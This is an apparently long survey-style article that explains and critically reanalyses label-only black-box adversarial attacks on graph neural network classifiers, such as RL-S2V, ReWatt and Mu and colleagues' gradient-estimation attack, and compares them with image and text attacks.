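RL-S2V uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Dai and colleagues set up the attack as follows.

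- The state is the graph with the changes made so far. If the attacker wants to change the label of one node in a larger graph, the state also includes that node.
- An action picks two nodes and flips the edge between them.
- The reward is zero until the attacker has made m flips. The attacker then queries the target and receives +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is correct.

A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. Q-learning, the method used here, finds a policy by estimating the best final reward still reachable after each action. The attacker then takes the action with the highest estimate.

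A graph of n nodes has n(n − 1)/2 possible edges, so the number of actions grows with the square of n. RL-S2V avoids scoring every edge by choosing the two ends of an edge one after the other, which takes about 2n scores. In a graph of 30 nodes, it scores 30 candidates for the first end and 29 for the second, or 59 in total, instead of 435 edges.

The two choices have separate value functions:

Q₁(s, a) = max over b of Q₂(s, a, b)

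Q₂(s, a, b) = r + max over a′ of Q₁(s′, a′)

Here s is the current graph, a and b are the chosen nodes, r is the reward and s′ is the graph after the flip. After the last flip, Q₂ equals r.

Suppose a graph has nodes A, B, C and D, one flip remains, and only flipping the edge between A and C would fool the model. Then Q₂ is +1 for that pair and −1 for every other pair. Q₁ is therefore +1 for A and C and −1 for B and D, so the attacker picks A, then C. If two flips remained, any first flip after which a second could fool the model would also be worth +1, so the label received at the end can guide earlier choices.

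If the values are exact, choosing an edge one node at a time still finds the best edge. But a trained network only approximates them, and if its estimates for both A and C as first nodes are too low, the attacker never considers the edge between them.

A graph neural network called structure2vec (the "S2V" in the attack's name) estimates these values. It can process graphs of any size, so Dai and colleagues trained one pair of value functions on all their graphs together. This helps because labels give little information. Most flips to a single graph may leave its label unchanged, but with hundreds of graphs some flips will succeed, and the network can use those successes to score edges in other graphs.

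### Labels, scores and gradients

Dai and colleagues compared RL-S2V with three simpler attacks that need different levels of access. RandSampling flips random edges. GradArgmax needs full access to the model and flips the edges with the largest loss gradients. GeneticAlg keeps a population of altered graphs, mixes their edges and randomly moves one end of some changed edges. The attack ranks the graphs by the target model's loss, so it needs scores. RL-S2V can also use the loss as its reward, but its published results use only labels.

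With labels alone, GeneticAlg could not rank graphs that hadn't yet fooled the target. A graph attack could instead search among misclassified graphs, as HLBB does with texts, and rank them by how few edges had changed. Dai and colleagues didn't try this.

Some later attacks based on reinforcement learning require scores. For example, *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) describes an attack that adds new nodes to a graph and uses the change in the target's loss as its reward.

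### Attacks on whole graphs

For whole graphs, Dai and colleagues generated 15,000 random graphs with one, two or three connected components (separate pieces) and trained structure2vec to count the components. The attacker could find the true count by tracing the edges and had to reject any edge flip that changed it, so every successful attack made the model miscount.

The table shows the target's percentage accuracy for graphs of three sizes and for models with two or five rounds of message passing. The last row gives results on 150 new graphs, on which the attacker could not query the target. Without an attack, the models labelled 95% to 99% of these new graphs correctly.

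| Attack | 15–20 nodes, 2 rounds | 5 rounds | 40–50 nodes, 2 rounds | 5 rounds | 90–100 nodes, 2 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 | 99.1 | 92.6 | 97.9 | 94.6 | 98.2 |
| RandSampling | 78.7 | 97.7 | 73.6 | 85.7 | 74.5 | 82.8 |
| GradArgmax (gradients) | 69.5 | 97.7 | 73.9 | 75.5 | 72.0 | 68.1 |
| GeneticAlg (scores) | 39.9 | 85.9 | 59.5 | 42.5 | 65.5 | 61.1 |
| RL-S2V (labels) | 42.9 | 91.3 | 61.0 | 49.5 | 66.1 | 64.7 |
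| RL-S2V, new graphs | 44.0 | 92.0 | 58.7 | 44.7 | 62.7 | 61.3 |

GeneticAlg beat RL-S2V in all 12 combinations of graph size and number of rounds that Dai and colleagues tested, but by at most 7 percentage points. GradArgmax did much worse, despite having full access to the model. Dai and colleagues suggest that the model's final pooling step spreads the gradient so evenly that most edges get similar gradients.

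These results provide little evidence about planning a sequence of flips. Wan, Kenlay and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation*, reran the experiment on the smallest graphs and allowed one flip per graph to match the original setting. A graph of 20 nodes has only 190 possible flips, so an attacker who sees only labels could try them all and find any that worked. GeneticAlg, with a population of 100 and ten rounds, could test more graphs than that.

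The random baseline was also weak in the original experiment because it queried the target with only one altered graph. Wan and colleagues allowed it up to 400 queries per graph and found it very strong. Even with repeats, 400 random draws would cover about 88% of 190 possible flips, so this result isn't surprising.

More impressively, RL-S2V did about as well on new graphs as on the graphs it was trained on, without any further queries. Dai and colleagues infer that the target makes consistent mistakes. Wan and colleagues may have found one of them. When they plotted successful examples from their own attack on these graphs, the added edges often closed a ring, a shape that was uncommon in the original graphs. A policy that had learned to close rings would also work on new graphs.

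The new graphs came from the same random generator as the training graphs, though, and the policy attacked the same target it had trained against. The target was also the same type of network as the attacker's own, which may have made the target's mistakes easier to learn.

### Attacks on single nodes

Dai and colleagues also attacked a graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard graph neural network, that classifies individual nodes. Three of the four datasets, Citeseer, Cora and Pubmed, are networks of scientific papers linked by citations, and the model predicts each paper's topic. The fourth, Finance, is a network of 2.4 million buyers, sellers and credit cards, and the model is used to detect abnormal transactions. The attacker could delete one edge within two steps of the target node. The true labels after a deletion are unknown here, and the only reason to assume they stay the same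 is that the change is small.

The table again shows accuracy in per cent. "Exhaustive search" tries every permitted deletion, so no attack can do better.

| Attack | Citeseer | Cora | Pubmed | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 81.0 | 79.9 | 88.7 |
| RandSampling | 67.6 | 78.5 | 79.0 | 87.4 |
| GradArgmax (gradients) | 63.0 | 71.3 | 72.4 | 86.3 |
| GeneticAlg (scores) | 63.7 | 71.2 | 72.3 | 86.0 |
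| RL-S2V (labels) | 62.7 | 71.2 | 72.8 | 85.4 |
| Exhaustive search | 62.5 | 70.7 | 71.8 | 85.2 |
| None, new nodes | 72.6 | 80.2 | 80.4 | 91.9 |
| RL-S2V, new nodes | 66.0 | 75.0 | 74.0 | 89.1 |
| Exhaustive search, new nodes | 62.6 | 70.8 | 71.0 | 88.9 |

On the nodes it was trained on, RL-S2V achieved 88% to 98% of the largest possible drop in accuracy. When the same policy was reused on new nodes, it achieved 93% on Finance but only 55% to 68% on the citation networks, which was still much better than random deletion.

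Exhaustive search also needs only labels. A paper in Cora has four links on average, so there are often few deletions to try. An attacker who can query the target about each node therefore has little reason to train a policy for this task.

### ReWatt: moving edges instead of flipping them

*Attacking Graph Convolutional Networks via Rewiring* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a later attack, ReWatt, that also learns a policy from labels. In both that paper and the conference version, *Graph Adversarial Attack via Rewiring* (2021), the attacker gets only the label of each altered graph from the target.

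ReWatt keeps one end of an existing edge fixed and moves the other to a node two steps away from the fixed end. In a friendship network, a person would drop one friend and befriend a friend of a friend. The number of edges stays the same, and the graph is less likely to split into disconnected parts. On the graphs that ReWatt attacked successfully in one Reddit dataset, the average number of connected components rose from 2.6 to 3.0, compared with 5.2 after the same number of ordinary additions and deletions.

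For each move, ReWatt's policy picks an edge, then chooses which end to keep, then picks a new neighbour for it. ReWatt queries the target after every move. The reward is +1 if the label has changed, which ends the attack, and −1/K if it hasn't, where K is the number of moves allowed. The penalty encourages short attacks.

Ma and colleagues trained and tested the policy on separate graphs. The table shows the percentage of test graphs whose label changed. One rewiring changes two edges, so RL-S2V was allowed two edge flips for every rewiring.

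| Dataset | Attack | 1 rewiring | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 12 classes | ReWatt | 14.4 | 21.6 | 23.4 |
| | RL-S2V | 9.5 | 18.5 | 21.1 |
| Reddit, 5 classes | ReWatt | 9.0 | 16.9 | 18.0 |
| | RL-S2V | 4.5 | 16.9 | 18.0 |
| IMDB | ReWatt | 23.0 | 23.3 | 23.3 |
| | RL-S2V | 2.0 | 6.0 | 3.3 |

ReWatt's advantage on the Reddit data is small. The five-class test set contained about 100 graphs, so the two attacks differ by roughly four graphs after one rewiring, and they tie after that. ReWatt's lead is much larger on IMDB, a set of graphs that link actors, but RL-S2V's success rate there fell from 6.0% to 3.3% when it could make six flips instead of four. RL-S2V probably trained badly on this dataset, because a well-trained policy could use dummy edges for the extra flips and shouldn't do worse.

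*Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* reports two explanations for ReWatt's advantage: a better balance between added and removed edges, and rewards after every move. Ma and colleagues have some evidence that the reward matters. On the 12-class Reddit data, with rewirings limited to 3% of the edges, success fell from 38.7% to 31.1% when they replaced the −1/K penalty with a fixed −0.5. They didn't test ordinary edge flips with ReWatt's rewards, which would have distinguished between the two explanations.

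Their success rates also include any change from the model's original prediction, even if that prediction was wrong. This could matter on the Reddit data, because a GCN that Wan and colleagues trained on the five-class version was right only 45% of the time. Some of the successes may therefore have replaced one wrong label with another or with the correct one.

### Training a policy or searching each graph

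A trained policy can attack a new graph with no queries, or with one query to check the result, while a search such as Sign-OPT or HLBB has to start again with each input. The policy therefore suits an attacker who wants to attack many similar graphs, or who can query the target freely now but not later.

When Wan and colleagues reran RL-S2V, it reached about the accuracy reported in 2018 but needed orders of magnitude more queries than their own method, GRABNEL, mainly because RL-S2V has to be trained before its first attack. GRABNEL searches each graph separately. It fits a simple statistical model to the target's scores for the graphs tried so far, then uses that model to choose the next graph to try. In this test, it was limited to 100 queries per graph. Because GRABNEL needs scores, the comparison doesn't show that a label-only search would be equally efficient.

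The number of queries saved also depends on how many graphs the attacker wants to alter. If training took 100,000 queries and a search took 100 per graph, the policy would use fewer queries in total only after 1,000 graphs. Wan and colleagues' comparison used a small test set, which favours the search.

RL-S2V can also be slow to run. *Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks* reports that on Pubmed, RL-S2V failed to finish within ten hours when allowed more than one flip. Mu and colleagues, who use it as a baseline, measured about two hours per graph on an IMDB dataset. Dai and colleagues calculated that the time to propose an attack grows only linearly with the number of nodes and edges, but each choice still requires a full pass through the attacker's network.

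An attacker can also learn a policy without using the target model. *Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks* introduces TANDIS, which also uses Q-learning but rewards each flip by how much it distorts the target node's neighbourhood, as measured by the attacker's own network. Training takes up to three hours per dataset. With five flips against a GCN on Cora, TANDIS reduced accuracy by 42.5% of its original value, compared with 7.6% for RL-S2V. But on Citeseer, RL-S2V did better against GNNGuard, a model designed to resist attacks, with a reduction of 28.6% compared with 13.6% for TANDIS. Feedback from the target model may be more useful when that model behaves unusually.

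RL-S2V may have been at a disadvantage in that comparison. With one flip, it reduced the GCN's accuracy on Cora by 3.4%, whereas the original results on new nodes amount to a 6.5% reduction. The later test allowed changes only to edges among a chosen set of nodes, which could explain some of the difference.

Searches on single graphs have also improved. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi et al., 2025) returned to evolutionary search, which works directly on edges and needs no gradients. On average, it lowered accuracy by about 11% more than the best previous attack.

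## Edge changes found with estimated gradients

Mu and colleagues attack models that classify whole graphs. They search each graph separately, as image attacks do with images, whereas RL-S2V learns a single rule from many graphs. They represent every possible edge flip by a number between 0 and 1, which lets them reuse the boundary distance from OPT and the one-query comparison from Sign-OPT.

### Edge flips as numbers

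The attacker keeps a vector Θ with one entry for each pair of nodes. If a pair's entry is at least 0.5, the attacker flips the edge between them, adding it if it is missing and deleting it if it exists. Replacing a yes-or-no choice with a continuous number is called relaxation.

If the attacker scales the vector up from zero, pairs flip one after another, starting with the largest entry. The boundary distance is the length at which the label first changes:

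g(Θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which f(h(A, λ·Θ/‖Θ‖)) ≠ f(A)

Here A is the original graph's table of edges, and h(A, ·) is the table after the flips. The attacker finds this length by binary search, as in an image attack. But a small step along the line usually leaves the graph unchanged, while it would always change an image slightly. A graph of 30 nodes has 435 pairs of nodes, so the line passes through at most 436 different graphs.

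### The two-edge example

A short boundary distance doesn't necessarily mean few flips. Mu and colleagues illustrate this with the vectors (0.61, 0.35) and (0.5, 0.5) for a graph in which only two edges can change. Both have a length of about 0.7, but the first flips one edge and the second flips two.

They therefore minimise a different quantity. If v is the vector at the boundary, they would like to count the entries of v that reach 0.5. A count has no useful gradient, so they add up the amounts by which the entries exceed 0.5:

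p(Θ) = Σ clip(vᵢ − 0.5)

where clip replaces negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1.

This objective ranks the two vectors in Mu and colleagues' own example in the wrong order. For (0.61, 0.35), p is 0.11, because only the first entry exceeds 0.5. For (0.5, 0.5), p is 0. An attacker who minimises p would choose the second vector, even though it flips twice as many edges. Mu and colleagues concede that the relaxed problem only approximates the original and may have a different optimum, and they rely on experiments to show that it works well enough.

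The example also can't occur quite as described. Along the direction of (0.61, 0.35), the first edge flips at length 0.58 and the second at length 1. No edge flips at 0.71, so the boundary can't be there. If flipping the first edge is enough to fool the model, the boundary vector is (0.5, 0.29). Then p is 0 for both directions, so the objective doesn't distinguish one flip from two.

The same problem affects larger graphs. If a set of flips fools the model and the attacker gives every pair in that set the same value, all the pairs reach 0.5 together and p is 0, whether the set has two flips or 200. The lowest possible value of p therefore doesn't identify the smallest change.

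The attack probably starts from such a vector, since its first step chooses a set of pairs and nothing in the description gives them different values. p can then hardly fall, yet the attack still reduces the number of flips. A plausible reason is that random noise makes the values unequal. For example, if the starting vector flips 12 pairs and their values then become unequal, the label may change once seven of them have reached 0.5. The binary search stops there, and the other five pairs keep their original status. This would be similar to restoration in text attacks, and it would work to some extent even if the estimated gradient were useless. A control with random directions and the same binary search would show how much the gradient adds, but Mu and colleagues didn't run one.

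### One query for each trial direction

To estimate the gradient of p, the attacker adds a random vector u to the current direction and tests whether p goes up or down. Measuring p in the new direction would take a binary search. The one-query test from Sign-OPT avoids this by checking the new direction at the distance already known for the old one. Mu and colleagues adapt the test by choosing the point in the new direction that has the same p as the old boundary point. They can calculate this point without any queries.

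Suppose the old boundary vector is (0.6, 0.5, 0), which flips the first two pairs and has a p of 0.1. In a new direction, the point with the same p is (0.45, 0.6, 0.1), which flips only the second pair. If the attacker submits that graph and the model misclassifies it, the boundary in the new direction is nearer than this point and p is lower, whereas if the model returns the original label, p is higher.

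Each trial then contributes only +1 or −1 for every pair of nodes, depending on the sign of that pair's entry in u and the result of the test. The attacker averages 100 trials, moves Θ in the direction opposite to the average, and repeats.

With the test, the attack needs far fewer queries, and its success rate is not noticeably lower. On the IMDB actor graphs, the test reduced the average number of queries from 12,943 to 1,800, and the success rate was 82% with or without it. On the other two datasets, it saved 82% to 84% of the queries, also with no loss of success.

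The attack also has a convergence theorem, but the bound is too loose to be informative. For a graph of 30 nodes and 100 trials per estimate, one term is about 48 before multiplying by any constants, and further iterations don't reduce it, while the gradients that Mu and colleagues estimated on five IMDB graphs had a size of about 0.1. The proof also assumes that the gradient of p changes gradually, but p can jump, for example where flipping a second edge cancels the effect of the first.

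### Searching clusters first

The attack still needs a misclassified graph to start from. An image attack can start from noise, but flipping random node pairs across a graph tends to produce a very large change. The method's graph-specific part is a search that tries smaller regions first.

1. Divide the graph into clusters of closely connected nodes, using a standard method, the Louvain algorithm.
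2. Take each cluster in turn. Choose a random share of the pairs inside it, flip them, and query the model. Repeat this five times for every node in the cluster.
3. If no cluster yields a wrong label, do the same with the pairs that join one cluster to another.
4. If that fails too, flip random pairs across the whole graph.

Throughout, the attacker keeps the successful graph with the fewest flips.

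A graph of 30 nodes with three clusters of ten has 45 pairs of nodes inside each cluster, 100 between any two clusters and 435 in total. The random share of pairs to flip is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so an average try flips about 22 pairs inside a cluster, 50 between two clusters, or 218 across the graph.

The table shows results against GIN, a common graph neural network, for the search alone and with the gradient steps added. COIL consists of graphs made from pictures of 100 objects, and NCI1 consists of small molecules. Each cell gives the success rate, the average number of flips in successfully attacked graphs and the average number of queries. The query counts in the last column include those used by the cluster search.

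| Dataset | Start from whole graph | Start from clusters | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| COIL | 84%, 14.5, 339 | 89%, 8.9, 175 | 92%, 4.3, 1,622 |
| IMDB | 57%, 17.6, 308 | 79%, 17.3, 293 | 82%, 16.2, 1,800 |
| NCI1 | 59%, 43.1, 463 | 88%, 12.6, 437 | 89%, 7.2, 1,822 |

Most of the attack's success comes from the initial search. On NCI1, starting with clusters raises the success rate from 59% to 88%, and the later steps together add one more percentage point. The later steps also reduce the number of edge flips, by roughly half on COIL and by 43% on NCI1. On IMDB, they take about 1,500 queries to remove one flip in sixteen.

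Mu and colleagues argue that clusters help because flips within one region push the model in the same direction, while scattered flips interfere with each other. A simpler possibility is that searching within clusters keeps the number of flips under the experiments' limit, which counts an attack as successful only if it flips at most 20% of all pairs. When the attacker flips a random share of the pairs in the whole graph, four tries out of five exceed that limit. In the example with three clusters, even flipping every pair inside one cluster stays well below it. A whole-graph search that drew shares only from 0 to 20% would separate the two explanations.

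The best search order also depends on the graphs. On COIL, 76% of successful starts came from inside a cluster. On the denser IMDB graphs, most came from links between clusters, and searching those links first worked about equally well.

Mu and colleagues estimate that clustering shrinks the search by a factor of about 2^(κ⁴), where κ is the number of clusters. That figure compares the number of possible graphs in each region, and no attacker would try those graphs one by one. In the experiments, clustering halved the number of queries on COIL but saved only about 5% on the other two datasets.

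### A weak random baseline

With a 20% budget, the full attack succeeded on 91.5% of the COIL graphs, while a random attack with the same number of queries succeeded on 9.25%. Mu and colleagues call this baseline the strongest form of random attack, because it keeps the smallest successful change it finds.

But the whole-graph start in the table is almost the same procedure as the random attack, and it succeeded on 84% of COIL graphs with about a fifth of the queries. Both choose at random what share of the pairs to flip, then keep the smallest set of flips that succeeds. The two results are hard to reconcile unless the random attack drew its share only once for each graph. Four graphs in five would then get a share above the budget, so the attack could not succeed on them.

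The whole-graph start is therefore the better baseline. The full attack beats it by 8 percentage points on COIL, with about ten fewer flips, and by 30 points on NCI1, with 36 fewer flips.

Other experiments confirm that random search can be strong on some graphs. Wan and colleagues limited flips to 3% of the square of the number of nodes, which is 27 flips for a graph of 30 nodes. On PROTEINS, a set of protein graphs, random search cut a GCN's accuracy from 71.7% to 19.5%, and their own score-based attack, GRABNEL, cut it to 10.8%. On COLLAB, whose graphs are larger, random search cut accuracy only from 79.7% to 67.0%, while GRABNEL cut it to 35.4%.

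A simpler version of GRABNEL replaces its statistical model with random choices but still commits to one flip at a time. On some tasks it was a very strong baseline for final success, although it needed more queries. It uses scores to decide which flip to keep, so an attacker who sees only labels couldn't copy it exactly. That attacker could still try single flips first, then random pairs, then random sets of three. For a COIL graph of average size, testing each possible flip on its own takes about 230 queries, well within the 1,600 that the full attack uses.

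### The comparison with RL-S2V

RL-S2V needs the number of flips to be set in advance, so Mu and colleagues ran their own attack first and gave RL-S2V the same perturbation rate. They also tuned RL-S2V to use a similar number of queries. On IMDB with a 15% budget, their attack succeeded on 72% of graphs and RL-S2V on less than 40%. Their attack took 109 seconds per graph, compared with two hours for RL-S2V.

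These conditions suit a search better than a policy, because they don't measure RL-S2V's ability to attack new graphs without queries. The limit on flips also came from the competing attack, which had already looked for a small change to each graph. The result is good evidence that a separate search works better when the attacker has fewer than 2,000 queries per graph.

Another figure from the same work is unreliable. The introduction gives success rates on NCI1 of about 92% for the new attack and 75% for RL-S2V, with a 10% budget. The detailed results give the new attack only 89% on NCI1 with a 20% budget, and a larger budget can't make the same attack less successful. The 92% probably belongs to COIL, because the next sentence gives an average of 4.33 flips, which is COIL's figure. The source of the 75% is unclear.

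### What a 20% budget allows

The introduction describes the budget as a share of the edges in a graph, but the formula in the algorithm divides by N(N − 1), which makes it a share of all pairs of nodes, connected or not. In a sparse graph, the same share gives a much larger budget under the formula than under the introduction's description.

| Dataset | Average nodes | Average edges | Flips allowed at 20% | Average flips used |
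|---|---|---|---|---|
| COIL | 21.5 | 54.2 | about 44 | 4.3 |
| IMDB | 19.8 | 96.5 | about 37 | 16.2 |
| NCI1 | 29.9 | 32.3 | about 86 | 7.2 |

For a molecule with 30 atoms, the budget allows 87 edge flips, enough to delete all of its roughly 32 bonds and add 55 new ones. Even a 5% budget allows 21 flips.

Successful attacks usually change far fewer edges than the budget allows, so the average number of changes is more informative than the budget. As a share of the average number of edges in a graph, it is about 8% for COIL, 17% for IMDB and 22% for NCI1. The NCI1 figure is equivalent to 2% of node pairs, which makes the change look much smaller.

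The NCI1 average of 7.2 flips per graph may also be too low. A separate count of edge types gives 12.8 added edges and 1.1 removed ones per graph, or about 14 flips. The same count gives 20.5 flips instead of 16.2 for IMDB, while the two figures for COIL agree. If 14 is right for NCI1, the attack changes the equivalent of 43% of the bonds in an average molecule, mostly by adding bonds. Few molecules could gain 13 bonds between existing atoms and still be chemically possible, so it is doubtful that the original label still applies.

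### Adding new nodes

An attacker on a social network may be unable to change the links between other people's accounts but can usually open new accounts. *Hard Label Black Box Node Injection Attack on Graph Neural Network* (Zhou, Dong and colleagues, 2022), a class project at the University of California, Los Angeles, adapts the method to this situation. The attacker adds a few nodes and optimises only the links between them and the original graph. The relaxation, the 0.5 threshold and the objective p stay the same, but the vector has entries only for pairs that include a new node.

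New nodes also need features. For COIL, where a node's features are its coordinates, Zhou and colleagues drew coordinates with the same mean and spread as those in the original graph. For NCI1, they chose atom types at random, in proportion to how often each occurs. In IMDB, every node has identical features, so no choice was needed. They initially attached each new node either to a random node or to the node with the most links.

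The table shows the results against GIN when new nodes start attached to the best-connected node.

| Dataset | New nodes allowed | Success | Average edges flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| COIL | 10% | 50% | 13.5 |
| COIL | 15% | 64% | 11.6 |
| IMDB | 10% | 28% | 167 |
| IMDB | 15% | 54% | 104 |
| NCI1 | 10% | 47% | 128 |
| NCI1 | 15% | 63% | 165 |

The success rates are well below those for flipping existing edges, as expected when the attacker has fewer options. The last rate, 63%, is doubtful because the counts of successful graphs give 52%.

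Many of the successful attacks didn't need the optimisation. With 10% new nodes, attaching them was enough to change the label in 35% of the successful attacks on COIL, 31% on NCI1 and 67% on IMDB. Zhou and colleagues count these as successes for the method.

The reported average of 167 flipped edges on IMDB is hard to believe. An average graph in that dataset has about 20 nodes, so two new nodes could have only about 40 links to it. A few very large graphs could raise the average, but probably not that far. The paper's conclusion mentions changes to edges "in the whole graph", which could explain the number, but then the attack would no longer be pure injection. Zhou and colleagues suggest that IMDB and NCI1 need more flips because they have only two classes, which could put the decision boundary further away than in COIL, which has 100.

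In another experiment on COIL, they attached the new nodes to the best-connected node and gave them features unlike that node's. With 20% new nodes, this version succeeded on 72% of graphs, using 823 queries and 9.4 flips on average. With 10% new nodes, it succeeded on 52%, compared with 50% for random coordinates.

The project left out the cluster search, which accounts for most of the original attack's success, so adapting that search to new nodes might help more than improving the gradient estimate. Zhou and colleagues list a better starting search as future work.

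*Model Inversion Attacks against Graph Neural Networks* (2022) uses label-only gradient estimates to reconstruct the graph that a model was trained on, rather than to fool the model. One of its two label-only methods compares an objective after opposite steps, a + μu and a − μu, and averages the results over many random directions. The objective must leave out the target model's loss, because labels don't reveal it.

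### Label-only graph attacks in 2025 and 2026

Label-only attacks on images and text kept improving in these years. For example, *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) describes TEA, an image attack that uses the outlines of objects to choose which pixels to change. TEA needed 251 queries on average to close 60% of the distance between its starting image and the original, while the next fastest attack needed 845. Nobody seems to have published a comparable advance on the attack by Mu and colleagues against graph classifiers.

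The closest recent work is EvA, an evolutionary attack by Akhondzadeh and colleagues designed to lower a model's accuracy on many nodes of one large graph at once. Accuracy is the share of correct labels, so the attacker can calculate it without scores. Because one query returns a label for every node, accuracy changes in small steps. A genetic search can therefore rank two altered graphs even when neither is a complete success.

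Accuracy guided the attack better than a measure built from scores. On CoraML, a citation network, a genetic attack guided by cross-entropy loss reduced accuracy to 78.9% when it could flip 5% of the edges. The same attack reduced accuracy to 54.0% when guided by accuracy itself. Cross-entropy loss also rises when already misclassified nodes become more wrong, so the attack wastes flips on them.

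Akhondzadeh and colleagues also argue against relaxing edges to numbers between 0 and 1, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to one edge, while a real flip is a large change, and two flips together can have the opposite effect to each one alone. Their evidence comes from attacks that compute gradients inside the model. Mu and colleagues avoid part of this problem by estimating gradients from graphs with edges actually flipped, often several at once. Their estimates still summarise the results as one number per pair of nodes, which can't represent two flips that work only in combination.

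EvA loses its advantage when the target is a single node. Accuracy is then either 0 or 1 and can't rank failed attempts, so Akhondzadeh and colleagues switch to a loss that needs the model's scores. They say that with labels alone, a genetic search would be practically the same as random search. That is true only if the search starts from a correctly classified graph, since misclassified graphs can still be ranked by their number of edge flips. EvA also needs many queries, which they acknowledge may be unrealistic for some attackers.

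Some other recent attacks use scores. The one in *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* reaches a misclassification rate of nearly 94% on Pubmed by adding one new node with a single link.

Other attacks use no feedback from the target model. *GAIM* (2024) changes node features using a surrogate model and treats access to the target's predictions as an impractical assumption. In *Blackknife*, Gao, Ren and colleagues (2026) attack graphs with several types of nodes, such as authors, papers and conferences, and several types of links. They train a surrogate on the links they can see around the target nodes, relax the choice of links to continuous values, and follow the surrogate's gradients, running the target model only on the finished graph. Each change deletes one link and adds another of the same type, so a target node keeps the same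 number of links of each type.

Newer attacks therefore still use the relaxation, but they take gradients from a surrogate instead of estimating them from labels. Gao and colleagues' attack needs no queries, but it assumes that the attacker knows the true labels of the target nodes and the features of their neighbours, neither of which Mu and colleagues require.

The standard benchmarks reflect the same shift. For *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) ran more than 453,000 node-classification experiments with seven attacks, none of them label-only. In their setup, the attacker has the training data and labels but doesn't know the target model. They aimed partly to check earlier claims under equal conditions, and found that the choice of target nodes and the way the target model was trained could completely change how strong an attack appeared.

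Ngo and colleagues also included a simple attack that picks edges using only each node's features and number of links. With one flip on Cora, it fooled a GCN on 13% of the target nodes, compared with 26% to 32% for the more elaborate attacks. Against GNNGuard, a defended model, the gap almost disappeared, at 6.3% compared with 6.7% to 8.4%. Ngo and colleagues recommend such baselines for all new attacks, and the odd random baseline in the COIL experiment shows why they matter.

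Almost all the newer attacks target single nodes, so they don't replace label-only attacks on whole graphs. A node attacker usually sees part of the large graph that the model was trained on, and can use it to build a surrogate. Wan and colleagues point out that someone attacking a classifier of separate graphs, such as molecules, may have no access to the training graphs or their labels. Without that access, the attacker has to learn from queries, and if the service returns only labels, the 2021 attack remains one of the few published options.

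## Which parts of the methods carry over between domains

Mu and colleagues could run an image attack on graphs because they first represented edge flips as continuous numbers. LeapAttack does something similar with words. HLBB does not, and keeps only the overall structure of the image attacks. The table compares image, text and graph attacks on the four steps, and an extra row shows how attackers narrow the search. "Relaxed" marks a step that works only after the attacker has represented words or edges as continuous numbers.

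| Step | Images | Text | Graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Misclassified start | Noise or another photograph | Kept, with random synonyms | Kept, with random edge flips in small regions first |
| 2. Reach the boundary | Binary search | Replaced by restoration | Relaxed: binary search over numbers from 0 to 1 |
| 3. Better direction | Labels of random trial steps | Relaxed in LeapAttack, replaced by genetic search in HLBB | Relaxed by Mu and colleagues, replaced by a learned policy in RL-S2V |
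| 4. Valid input | Clip pixel values | Replaced by a choice among listed synonyms | Replaced by a cut-off at 0.5 |
| Narrower search | Coarse patterns, patches | Replaced by synonym sets | Replaced by node clusters |

Every step in the image column also runs unchanged on image transformers. PAR replaces the binary search, but transformers don't require this change.

### Where the search starts

Some label-only attacks start from the original input, although Ye and colleagues call a misclassified start a necessary condition for any such attack, on images or text. RL-S2V starts from the original graph, and LimeAttack starts from the original text. PivotAttack, by Liang and colleagues, also works outwards from the original text. They argue that the usual "outside-in" search is inefficient because it begins with a heavily altered text and has to cross a vast space to get back. PivotAttack instead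 looks for a set of pivot words, treating the choice as a bandit problem. In their tests, it had a higher success rate than earlier attacks and used fewer queries.

Working outwards from the original input is more promising for text than for images. Saxena's test showed that replacing a single word with a synonym often changes a review's classification, so the original text can be right next to the decision boundary. An image is rarely that close to the boundary in a random direction.

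### Binary search and restoration

Ye and colleagues replace the binary search with restoring original words, because the midpoint between two texts usually doesn't correspond to a text. Mu and colleagues can still use binary search, since the 0.5 cut-off turns every point on the line they search into a real graph.

Restoration would also work on graphs, and it would take far fewer queries than the gradient stage. On COIL, the cluster search leaves about nine flips, and the gradient stage takes about 1,450 more queries to reduce that to 4.3. Trying to undo nine flips one at a time takes nine queries, or at most 45 if the search restarts after each success. Mu and colleagues didn't test this.

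PAR is essentially restoration for images. The targeted version shows this most clearly. It starts from a photograph of the target class, so it clears a square by pasting in the same square from the original image. Shi and colleagues report a median distance of 39.8 for PAR, 52.6 for the Boundary Attack and 92.2 for HopSkipJump on the hybrid model r26_s32.

Text is already divided into words, but an image attacker has to choose how much to restore at once, and the choice matters a lot. On vit_s16, starting with 7 × 7 squares and going down to single pixels left a median distance of 24.9, while starting with 56 × 56 squares and stopping at 7 × 7 left 8.6. Text attacks could probably also benefit from starting with larger pieces. HLBB and HQA-Attack restore one word at a time, even in a long review where the random start has changed 40 words. Restoring a whole sentence first, and single words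 only where that fails, might save many queries.

### Directions and the way back to a valid input

Sign-OPT's one-query comparison is the part of the direction estimate that carries over most easily. It needs a known distance in the current direction and a way to build a real input at a matching distance in another direction. Relaxed edges provide both, and the comparison cut the queries in Mu and colleagues' graph attack by over 80%. The text attacks LeapAttack and TextHoaxer do not use binary search, so they have no measured distance to compare against.

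Graphs can have far fewer dimensions to search than images, but this advantage depends on a smooth decision boundary, which graph models don't have. A graph of 30 nodes has 435 node pairs, while an ImageNet photograph has 150,528 pixel values. If the boundary were smooth, 100 labels would give a direction estimate with a cosine of nearly 0.4 to the true direction for the graph, compared with 0.02 for the photograph.

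Ye and colleagues came close to separating the borrowed part of LeapAttack from the text-specific part by testing one version without the gradient estimate and another without restoration. The table gives the share of words changed when the target is WordCNN.

| Dataset | Full LeapAttack | Random words instead of the gradient | No restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 10.7% | 13.0% | 12.9% |
| AG News | 9.0% | 13.3% | 15.5% |
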